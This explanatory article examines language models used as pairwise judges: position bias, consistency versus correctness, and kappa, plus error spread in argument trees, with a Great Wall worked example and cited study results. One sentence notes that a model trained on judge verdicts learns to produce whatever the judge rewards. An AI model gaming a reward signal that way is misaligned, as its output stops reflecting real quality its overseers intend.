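# How reliable language models are as judges of competing arguments, and how their errors spread through a tree of arguments

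## What is a judge model asked to do when it compares two arguments?

A judge model is a language model that decides which of two texts is better, or how good a single text is. Companies and researchers use judge models to rank chatbots, train new models and check factual claims, mostly to avoid paying people to read the texts. Some claim-checking systems write arguments for and against a claim, then arguments for and against those arguments. A judge model decides between the opposing arguments, and the system uses its verdicts to compute whether the original claim is true. How far the result can be trusted depends on how accurate the individual verdicts are and how much the wrong ones affect the final answer.

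A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. A person or another program gives it some text, called the prompt, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most systems pick with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Some developers train models further on examples of verdicts, but anyone can use a general-purpose model as a judge by instructing it in the prompt to act as one.

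### Scoring one text, or choosing between two

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes the short prompts used in the study. For a pairwise comparison, a program pastes a user's question and two answers into a template. The instructions tell the model to act as an impartial judge, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The model writes a brief explanation and ends with its verdict, which is A, B, or C for a tie. The program reads the letter, or records an error if no letter appears in the right format.

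In single scoring, the judge gets almost the same prompt with only one answer and rates that answer from 1 to 10. Either prompt can also include a reference solution, which helps when the question has a known answer, as in mathematics.

Scoring each text separately takes far fewer calls to the model than comparing every pair. Ten texts take 10 calls to score and 45 to compare, while a hundred take 100 and 4,950. But separate scores can miss small differences, so two good texts may both get an 8 when one is slightly better. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to change more than relative verdicts if the judge model changed.

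*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim-checking system that shows the judge a statement with one argument for it and one against, and asks which argument is stronger "specifically with regard to the statement's truth". Before comparing the arguments, the judge also scores each one on its own from 0 to 1. This score is the argument's intrinsic strength.

### Why the practice spread

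By early 2023, developers had tuned their models into chat assistants that people clearly preferred to the raw models they were built from, but the standard tests, which relied on short answers that a program could check, barely showed the difference. People could see the difference, but Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". A judge model is fast and gives a written reason with each verdict.

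"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) systematically compared model judges with human judges. The same team had used a model as a judge in a blog post that March, and other groups were trying it too, but without such a comparison. The paper's test set, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, spread evenly over eight categories from creative writing to mathematics. Six models answered them. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing the answers, and judge models compared the same answers.

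Excluding ties, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with a human judge 85% of the time. Two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, and chance would give 50%. These figures made the method respectable, but agreement was lower when ties were included. The researchers also counted it as a tie when GPT-4 changed its verdict after the answers swapped places. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, against 33% for chance. Agreement also rose from about 70% when the two competing models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. For two decent arguments, it would probably be closer to 70%.

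The practice has since spread beyond chatbot rankings. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gives two main uses for pairwise judging: automatic evaluation, and learning from AI feedback, where a judge's preferences replace human ones in training. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates single scoring with jobs that need an absolute mark, such as grading against a rubric or giving feedback to students. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests both kinds of judge as the training signal for tasks where no program can check the answer. A model trained this way learns to produce whatever the judge rewards.

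Judge models are also used in debate, where two models argue opposite sides of a question and the judge picks the winner. Wadhwa and colleagues trace this idea to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and others. Methods that check claims using trees of arguments are partly based on debate.

These jobs differ in whether a right answer exists. *CompassVerifier* (2025) distinguishes subjective judgment, where the judge expresses a preference and there is no answer key, from objective judgment, where the judge checks a response against a known answer. Comparing two arguments about a factual claim fits neither category neatly. The claim is true or false whatever anyone prefers, but the judge has no answer key because the purpose of the comparison is to find the answer.

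### The argument tree, with one example

The claim that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon is false. NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005) states that the wall "certainly isn't visible from the Moon", and cites the Apollo 12 astronaut Alan Bean, who walked on the Moon, as saying that no man-made object is visible from there. The belief is older than spaceflight. Scientific American's *Is China's Great Wall Visible from Space?* reports that it appeared in a 1932 Ripley's Believe It or Not! cartoon.

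An argument tree for this claim might look like this:

- Root claim: The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon.
  - Supporter: The wall is thousands of kilometres long, so it is big enough to see.
    - Reply: The wall winds over hills and has much the same colour as the ground, so its length does not make it stand out.
  - Attacker: Visibility depends on the wall's width, which is only a few metres.
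    - Reply: Long, thin things can be visible from very far away. Astronauts in orbit see roads across deserts.

The root claim is the statement at the top, whose truth the system has to decide. A supporter is an argument for the statement directly above it, and an attacker is an argument against that statement. Each reply here attacks the statement directly above it. The remark about desert roads attacks the root claim's attacker, so it helps the root claim.

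Depth is the number of levels below the root claim, here two. Breadth is the number of supporters, and equally of attackers, that each statement gets. A complete tree of depth two and breadth one would hold six arguments, because each of the two upper arguments would have a supporter as well as an attacker. The example leaves out those two supporters to stay readable. A contest needs a supporter and an attacker of the same statement, so the example has only one for the judge to decide, length against width. The judge can still score each reply on its own. A system of this kind then works from the bottom up. The replies change how much the arguments above them count, and those arguments raise or lower the root claim's score. A statement's score after this process is its final strength.

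The argument about width should win, because the wall is too narrow to see from the Moon. *Is it Really Possible to See the Great Wall of China* (López-Gil, 2008) gives the wall's length as about 7,300 km, its width as usually less than 6 m, and the Moon's distance as at least 350,000 km. At that distance, 6 m covers an angle of 6 ÷ 350,000,000, or about 0.000000017 radians. A normal eye can separate details about one arcminute apart, which is a sixtieth of a degree, or 0.00029 radians. That is roughly 17,000 times the wall's angle, so López-Gil calculates that an observer's eyesight would have to be about 17,000 times sharper than normal. Scientific American's *No, You Can't See the Great Wall of China from Space* assumes a width of 10 m and still gets an angle of only a ten-thousandth of an arcminute.

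The reply about roads is true, and it weakens the attacker's reasoning, because the eye can detect a long line that is too thin to resolve if the contrast is high. López-Gil cites experiments in which a black line on a bright background remained detectable down to about two arcseconds, a thirtieth of an arcminute. An object narrower than one arcminute is therefore not always invisible. From the Moon, though, a six-metre wall covers about 0.0035 arcseconds, more than 500 times too thin even by this easier standard. The reply matters for an observer in low orbit but not for one on the Moon.

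Every fact about the wall in this tree is true. The wall is thousands of kilometres long and only a few metres wide. The judge has to decide which fact bears on the question, because checking the facts can't settle the contest. It is harder to get a language model to do this than to check facts.

### Consistency, bias and correctness

Calling a judge model "reliable" may mean any of three things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

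A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict each time it receives the same prompt, such as one comparing the length argument with the width argument. It is biased if something irrelevant sways its verdict, such as which argument came first, which one is longer, or whose name is on it. Its verdict is correct if it picks the argument that better shows whether the claim is true, which in the example is the width argument.

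A judge that always picked the argument with more words would be perfectly consistent. It would give the same verdict on the same pair every time, even if the arguments swapped places, so it would pass a fairly demanding test of stability. It would also be completely biased, because an irrelevant feature would decide every verdict. It would get the Great Wall question right if the argument about width were longer, and wrong if someone padded the argument about length with the wall's history and the number of its watchtowers. Over many claims, if the better argument were the longer one half the time, this judge would do no better than chance.

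A judge can also be wrong without being biased by irrelevant features of the prompt. It might ignore the arguments' order, how long they are and any names, and still wrongly choose the length argument, because the old story about the Moon appears in its training text far more often than an explanation of the optics of the eye.

Agreement with people doesn't always show that a judge is right, either. Human preference is about the only standard for a travel post about Hawaii, one of the MT-Bench tasks, but a sum has a correct answer. Zheng and colleagues describe a question about a customer who buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One answer put the total at $115 and the other at $295. GPT-4, acting as judge, worked through the purchases, wrote 100 + 90 + 90 = 295, and declared the second answer correct. It replied $280 when given the same question without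 the answers, so it could do the sum but was misled by the wrong answer it was judging.

### Random and systematic error

A wrong verdict can come from a random error or a systematic one, and the two have different remedies. A random error varies from one attempt to the next. For example, the model may happen to pick a bad word when it would have picked a better one on another run. A systematic error recurs whenever the same conditions do, and the judge that counts words makes only errors of this kind.

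Suppose two judges each get 70% of verdicts right over a large set of pairs of arguments, with no ties. The noisy judge has an independent 70% chance of being right each time it judges a pair. The fixed judge is always right on 70% of the pairs and always wrong on the other 30%. Their results look the same after one pass over the set, but differ if each judge compares every pair three times and the majority verdict is used. The noisy judge's accuracy rises to 78.4%, which is the chance that all three verdicts are right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441). The fixed judge stays at 70% no matter how many times it repeats the comparison. Yet the fixed judge does better on a consistency test, because it always agrees with itself, while two verdicts from the noisy judge on the same pair match only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

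The gain from voting depends on the judges' errors being independent, meaning that learning that one judge has erred doesn't change the chance that another has. If two judge models each err on 30% of pairs, independently, they err together on 9%. If they err on exactly the same pairs, they err together on 30%, and the second judge adds cost without improving accuracy. Different models learn from much the same text, and López-Gil notes that the myth about the wall has appeared in books, board games and television contests, so three models from three companies could easily share that mistake.

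Independence also matters between the contests in a single tree. Random errors partly offset each other, because some will favour the root claim and others will count against it. But if the judge is biased towards longer texts, and the model that wrote the supporters was wordier than the one that wrote the attackers, every error this bias causes at the first level pushes the root claim towards true.

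## How is a judge's reliability measured, and what do the measures miss?

A single verdict doesn't show whether the judge weighed the arguments, followed an irrelevant habit or got lucky. Researchers therefore repeat the identical prompt, swap the order of the two arguments, and compare the verdicts with an answer key if they have one.

### Repeating the prompt and swapping the arguments

Test-retest reliability is how far a judge agrees with itself when someone repeats the identical question. In its simplest form it is a share:

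test-retest reliability = pairs of repeated verdicts that match ÷ all pairs of repeated verdicts

The flip rate comes from showing the judge the same two arguments in both orders:

flip rate = argument pairs on which the verdict changes after the swap ÷ all argument pairs

A judge flips when it favours a different argument after the order is swapped. A judge that picks the width argument about the Great Wall in both orders has not flipped, even though its answer changes from A to B. Some papers also use "flip rate" for a different measure, how often the verdict changes between identical runs.

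Net position bias pools the verdicts from both orders and counts how often the first slot wins:

net position bias = |P(first wins) − 0.5|

Each argument appears once in each slot, so a judge that considers only content gives the first slot half the wins and scores 0. The worst possible score is 0.5.

None of the four hypothetical judges below is useful. In each case, there are no ties, and the better argument is longer half the time.

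| How the judge decides | Test-retest reliability | Flip rate | Net position bias | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first slot | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Always picks the first slot on half the pairs and the second slot on the rest | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Always picks the longer argument | 100% | 0% | 0 | 50% |

The judge that always picks the first slot will choose the length argument whenever that comes first and the width argument whenever that comes first, so its test-retest reliability is perfect. If it instead always picked the first slot on some pairs and the second slot on equally many others, its net position bias would be 0, the same as a fair judge's. Only the flip rate would show that the order decides every verdict. The judge that counts words passes all three tests, because neither repeating the question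 nor swapping the order changes its verdict.

Without ties, a judge's net position bias is at most half its flip rate, and it can be far lower. Let *a* be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot in both orders, and *b* the share on which it picks the second slot in both. On the remaining pairs it picks the same argument in both orders, so the first slot gets half of those verdicts. Then P(first wins) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)/2 = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*)/2. The net position bias is the distance of this probability from 0.5, which is |*a* − *b*|/2, and the flip rate is *a* + *b*.

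A judge's flip rate, the share of comparisons where its verdict changes when the order is swapped, depends on how a study counts ties. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, the judges kept their verdict on 64.8% of comparisons. They picked the first slot in both orders on 15.0% and the second slot in both on 4.2%. Most of the remaining 16% were presumably verdicts that moved to or from a tie. Counting those as flips could nearly double the flip rate, from 19.2% to as much as 35.2%.

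Averaging the two orders can also hide a model's habit of choosing the same label. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, each with two options, and swapped the labels on half the draws. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in 20 out of 20 draws under both orderings, so each option won exactly half the time, as expected from a model with no preference. The dilemmas had no right answer, but the arithmetic is the same for a judge of arguments. A 50% average may mean that the arguments are equally good or that the judge chose a label without comparing them.

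### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts that match a reference, which may be a human vote or a known correct answer. It flatters a judge because guesses match too. Cohen's kappa subtracts the matches that luck would produce. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To find *c*, the rate of agreement expected by chance, one multiplies the rates at which the two raters use each label and adds up the products. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each use one label for 95% of items and the other for 5%. By chance, they would agree on 90.5% of items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is about −0.05, even though 90% agreement looks impressive.

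Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement and works with more than two sets of verdicts, so it is useful for repeated runs. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

RewardBench, a widely used test set, shows why the correction matters. It consists of pairs of responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, covering chat, safety and reasoning. Its standard loading program for judge models puts every chosen response in slot A, so a judge that always answered A would get 100% raw agreement. Kappa doesn't solve this problem, because when the answer key contains only A, chance agreement equals observed agreement and kappa falls to 0 for good and bad judges alike. Shuffling the positions does solve it.

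### Human preference and correct answers

The human votes in MT-Bench record which answer people liked better. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that these votes are a poor guide on hard questions, because crowd workers short of time may favour an answer that is longer or merely sounds plausible. They propose that judges first check whether a response addresses the question, then whether it is correct, and consider style only when comparing responses that pass both tests.

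Their test set, JudgeBench, holds 350 pairs made to fit that order. The researchers had GPT-4o answer exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics problems and programming tasks that a program can mark. It answered each one several times, and they kept those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each pair sets a right answer against a wrong one from the same model, so the two are similar in style. Building the pairs this way makes them especially hard for the model that wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of the pairs in a second set built from its own answers.

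Tan and colleagues show each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 50.9%, which they describe as no better than random guessing. But a judge that tossed a new coin for each order would be right both times on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picked the first slot would score 0. GPT-4o therefore did better than coin tossing, though perhaps no better than a judge that consistently followed an irrelevant feature such as word count, which would score 50%.

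Judging was about as hard as solving. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the underlying questions correctly when asked directly, and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly when given a more elaborate prompt. The two abilities differed more within individual subjects, where models were better at judging mathematics than doing it but worse at judging code than writing it.

JudgeBench is closer than MT-Bench to the kind of judging an argument tree requires, but the match is imperfect. Each of its pairs consists of rival solutions to one problem, whereas two opposing arguments may both consist entirely of true statements, as in the Great Wall example.

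### Twenty-one judges on three test sets

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison to use all these measures. It tested 21 judge models from nine providers on MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons), JudgeBench (350) and RewardBench (2,981, with shuffled positions), collecting about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. Every judge ran at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token, and at 0 the software should always take the most probable one.

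For 17 of the judges the researchers also repeated each comparison three to five times in both orders on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. They measured net position bias for all 21, on MT-Bench only. These are the results for seven of the judges:

| Judge | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Net position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.875 |
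| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.841 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.715 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.578 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.013 | 0.137 | 0.196 | 0.372 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 | 0.283 |

Of the 17 judges, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest test-retest reliability but also the highest net position bias. Its kappa on JudgeBench was the third lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same combination in milder form. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox, although the two properties are compatible, since a judge that always picks the first slot is both perfectly consistent and completely biased. MiniMax M2.7, by contrast, was the least stable judge on MT-Bench, yet its kappa on JudgeBench was among the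 five highest. Anyone choosing between Qwen and MiniMax by test-retest reliability would pick Qwen, the worse judge by kappa.

Across the 21 judges, net position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Several judges with low net bias still changed their verdicts often when the order of the answers was swapped. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, had a net bias of only 0.013 but changed its verdict on 13.7% of MT-Bench pairs.

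Some of those flips are noise, because a swap also means calling the model again. MiniMax M2.7 disagreed with itself on about 11% of repeated comparisons without any swap, against 18% with one, so the order explains perhaps half of its flips or less. Qwen 3 8B disagreed with itself on under 1% of repeats and flipped on 19% of swaps, and almost all of that must come from the order. (The paper's appendix labels the test-retest figures as Krippendorff's alpha, but they fit the other published columns only if they are plain shares of matching verdicts.)

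The published bias figures call for some caution, because nine of the 17 judges have a net bias above half their flip rate, which is impossible without ties. Qwen 3 8B's net bias of 0.192 exceeds even its full flip rate of 0.189. Ties may be the reason, though the paper's definition of bias doesn't mention them. If ties stay in the denominator, an unbiased judge that calls a tie on 20% of comparisons picks the first slot only 40% of the time and appears to have a bias of 0.1. The case against Qwen 3 8B doesn't depend on the bias figure, because its flip rates are bad enough on their own.

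Most judges were less consistent on harder material. The median flip rate rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench. Kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, while on MT-Bench all 21 judges fell between 0.376 and 0.511. Agreement with human preference votes therefore barely distinguishes judges that differ widely in how often they recognise a correct answer.

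Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and changed its verdict on only 7.7% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. But on JudgeBench it ranked twentieth, with a kappa of 0.283 and a flip rate of 25.3%. It agreed with the JudgeBench answer key 66.4% of the time. Suppose there were no ties among the 350 pairs and the judge was equally accurate in either order. On a flipped pair it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so flips supply half of 25.3%, or about 12.7 points, of the 66.4%. That leaves about 54% of pairs on which it is right in both orders and 21% on which it is wrong in both. Discarding every verdict that changed after a swap would not remove that 21%, and 28% of the remaining verdicts would be wrong.

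Norman and colleagues also report almost no preference for longer answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge on MT-Bench. This is surprisingly low, given that in *PRIMEAPE* humans chose the longer response 60.2% of the time and judges 64.9%. Norman and colleagues warn against extending their result beyond the one prompt they used.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies in its count of judges in the repeated runs, which is 16 in the main text and 17 in the appendix, and in Llama's fall, which is 14 places in one passage and 15 in another. None of this changes the main pattern, but it is safer to treat the individual figures as approximate.

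### A kappa that doesn't add up

Norman and colleagues' main claim is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by about 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges. They attribute the gap to chance agreement. With three balanced labels (A, B and tie), two raters agree a third of the time by chance, so they write that raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

It doesn't. The formula gives (0.85 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333), which is about 0.78. To get 0.48 from an agreement of 0.85, chance agreement would have to be 71%. That would take very lopsided labels, because balanced labels make chance agreement as low as it can be. (The paper has this the wrong way round and states that balance raises it.)

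A likelier explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. The raw figure leaves out every pair that the human called a tie. The appendix lists the MT-Bench labels as A, B or tie, but the paper doesn't state whether kappa also leaves out ties. If kappa includes them and chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 implies raw agreement of about 65%. Zheng and colleagues found a similar rate for GPT-4 and humans, who agreed 66% of the time with ties included and 85% without them. The corresponding kappas are 0.49 and 0.70.

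The other test sets support this reading, since their answer keys contain no ties. If chance agreement is set at one half, the formula comes within nine points of the published kappa for every judge on JudgeBench, and within three for 14 of the 21. On MT-Bench, it gives values 19 to 25 points higher than the published ones. So for a judge with 85% raw agreement, chance accounts for about 15 points of the gap between raw agreement and kappa, and the rest probably comes from including ties when calculating kappa. Reporting kappa is still good advice, but it should be calculated on the same items as raw agreement.

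### The same prompt, run again

Even at temperature 0, a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical prompts through Google's cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests answered by ten models, verdicts differed in 0.13% of repeated comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how the platform batches requests and spreads them across hardware, which can change the rounding in the calculations, but did not test this.

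All of Gemini 2.5 Pro's instability came from 12.5% of the comparisons; on the rest, it gave the same verdict all ten times. On the unstable comparisons, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. Most of these were probably close calls. The noise hardly affected which models beat the baseline, because a leaderboard averages hundreds of verdicts. An argument tree doesn't have the benefit of averaging if each verdict comes from a single run, and a contest between two decent arguments is the kind of close call on which judges are inconsistent.

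Judges are less consistent at higher temperatures. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with random sampling. On 761 MT-Bench comparisons, Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3 32B, all below the 0.8 that researchers commonly ask for. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that at temperature 1, both of its judges were perfectly consistent on many of the 29 tasks, but each had a rate of changed verdicts above 20% on eight of them.

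Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested whether the repeated runs were useful, on a task where the judge decides if a summary is consistent with its source. A majority vote over three runs raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 69.8% to 72.3%. If its errors had been independent, the vote would have raised it to about 78%, so most of its errors must recur from run to run. They conclude that turning sampling off hurts performance, but the evidence is weak. For all three models, accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is within one standard deviation of the variation between runs.

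### Judges that reason before they answer

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Norman and colleagues turned this off where they could, to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro still had a reasoning budget of 128 tokens, and the configuration table lists no suppression for MiniMax M2.7 or GPT-oss 120B. The researchers had predicted that three models built for reasoning would have a net position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. This is little evidence about whether reasoning helps, because the other two, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, had their reasoning turned off.

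In studies that compare the same model with reasoning on and off, the model usually judges better with reasoning on. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench. With reasoning on, the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 83.4% to 91.3%, and its accuracy on the hard chat questions rose from 60.1% to 78.8%. Tan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% on JudgeBench with low reasoning and 80.9% with high reasoning.

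*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) has newer figures for a model of similar size. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5-4B changed 43.1% of its JudgeBench verdicts when the answers swapped places. With reasoning on, it reached 84.0% accuracy and matched the far larger GPT-5.6 running without reasoning, but took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop.

The gains from reasoning depend on the task. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found no consistent improvement when Qwen3-32B judged long documents. On one set of research reports, reasoning raised its accuracy from 38% to 46%, still worse than guessing. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were 96.5% accurate at the default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort, which left little room for improvement overall. But even on the ambiguous cases, accuracy was about 64% at both settings.

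Reasoning does not remove position bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found reasoning models less prone to bias than other models, but lists position bias among the problems that remain. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models tended to favour the later option, though they resisted bias better than ordinary language models on factual questions. In Won and colleagues' value dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same letter after the options were swapped on 61% of items in its ordinary subscription client, 39% through the developer interface and 22% with reasoning switched on. None of these studies applies all three measures (repeated trials, swapped orderings and an answer key) to the strongest 2026 models with reasoning on, which is how a careful builder of argument trees would want to use them.

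## How does the order of two arguments change the verdict?

A judge comparing the length and width arguments about the Great Wall has to read one of them first. The effect of the order depends on how strongly the judge favours the first or second position and how closely matched the arguments are. A mathematical model with one number for each of these two factors describes the effect well.

### Quality gap and position offset

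The model uses log-odds. If *p* is the probability that the judge picks the first argument, the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, log-odds of 1 mean 73%, and log-odds of −1 mean 27%. The model is:

log-odds that the judge picks the first argument = *q* + *b*

The quality gap *q* is how much better the first argument is than the second by the judge's own standard. The position offset *b* is positive if the judge favours the first slot and negative if it favours the second. Swapping the arguments reverses the sign of *q* but does not change *b*. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply this model to language models acting as judges and credit it to the statisticians Davidson and Beaver (1977).

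Suppose the judge rates the width argument 0.3 better than the length argument and has an offset of 0.5 in favor of whichever argument comes first. With the width argument first, the log-odds of picking it are 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the judge picks it 69% of the time. With the length argument first, the log-odds of picking the length argument are −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so the judge picks it 55% of the time and the width argument 45%. With no offset, the judge would pick the width argument 57% of the time in either order.

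Swapping the order changes the more probable choice exactly when |*q*| is smaller than |*b*|. The log-odds in favour of the width argument are *q* + *b* when it comes first and *q* − *b* when it comes second. The more probable choice changes when these have opposite signs, which means that their product, *q*² − *b*², is negative. In the next table, the offset stays at 0.5 and the gap varies.

| Quality gap | Better argument wins when first | Better argument wins when second | Does the favourite flip? |
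|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69% | 45% | Yes |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | No |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | No |

Order therefore changes the verdict most often on close pairs. A judge that always gives its more probable answer, as at temperature 0, would flip on every pair with a gap below 0.5 and on none above it. With the same offset, a judge can look reliable on easy pairs and poor on close ones, so the position-bias figures for the 21 judges in the previous section partly reflect how many close pairs the test sets contained.

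Random sampling makes the offset harder to detect. In the example, a judge that samples its answers will favour different arguments in the two orders 52% of the time, but it would do so 49% of the time with no offset. Running each order once on a close pair is therefore almost useless for measuring position bias.

A model with a position offset for each judge fits real verdicts fairly well. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reanalysed 65,208 judgments from four datasets, starting with a model that had a quality score for each chatbot and a sensitivity for each judge. Adding the position offset cut the error in predicting unseen verdicts by 14–23%, far more than adding answer length or whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. The most extreme judge, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters, picked the first answer in over 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs.

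Other judges favour the second slot. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates offsets on SummEval, a set of news summaries, of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If these are log-odds, as in the model above, Haiku would pick the second of two equally good summaries about 91% of the time. On 908 pairs where swapping the order affected its answer, Haiku chose the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot in both orders once.

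### The lean changes with the task

One offset per judge is a simplification. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 judges on 22 tasks from MT-Bench and from DevBench, which covers software design. The number of evaluations is given as over 150,000 in the abstract but more than 100,000 in the body. The paper came out in December 2025, but most of the judges date from 2023 and 2024.

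The study used three measures. Repetition stability is the average share of repeated runs that give the judge's most common answer, which is a form of test-retest reliability. Position consistency is 1 minus the flip rate. Preference fairness runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first slot, through 0, for a balanced judge, to 1, for a judge that always picks the second.

Repetition stability was above 0.85 for nearly all the judges, even at temperature 1, while position consistency was often far lower. Random variation therefore can't explain most of the flips. These are the results for seven models, three of them from a supplementary test of open models:

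| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.66 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.68 | −0.07 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 | −0.21 | 0.54 | −0.45 |

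Llama 4 Scout looks like a decent judge on MT-Bench, but on DevBench it picked the second slot almost regardless of content. Gemma 3n slightly favored the first slot on MT-Bench and strongly favored the second on DevBench. Shi and colleagues also cite GPT-4 as a judge that switched which slot it favored, though its preference on MT-Bench was too small to mean much. Someone who builds an argument tree can't assume that a position bias measured on chatbot answers will be the same for arguments.

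Some of the difference between the columns may come from the answer options rather than the task. One benchmark let the judge call a tie and the other forced it to choose a winner, though the main text and the appendix disagree about which was which. A judge that can call a tie doesn't have to pick a winner when the contest is close.

To find out what else predicts position bias, Shi and colleagues used stepwise regression, which adds and removes possible predictors, keeping those that improve the fit. The judge's identity, the task and the quality gap all mattered, but length hardly did. On MT-Bench, the quality gap was the best predictor of consistency, just ahead of the judge's identity. On DevBench, the judge's identity mattered much more.

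The result for the quality gap is partly circular. Shi and colleagues calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts, and they counted every flipped verdict as half a win for each side. Flips therefore pull the win rate towards 50% and make two models look closely matched. With any judge, a model with an overall win rate of 90% can't have flips on more than 20% of its comparisons. The conclusion that judges flip more on closely matched pairs is probably still right, because the additive model predicts it and most of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested flipped more on JudgeBench, whose pairs are closely matched.

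### Possible causes inside the model

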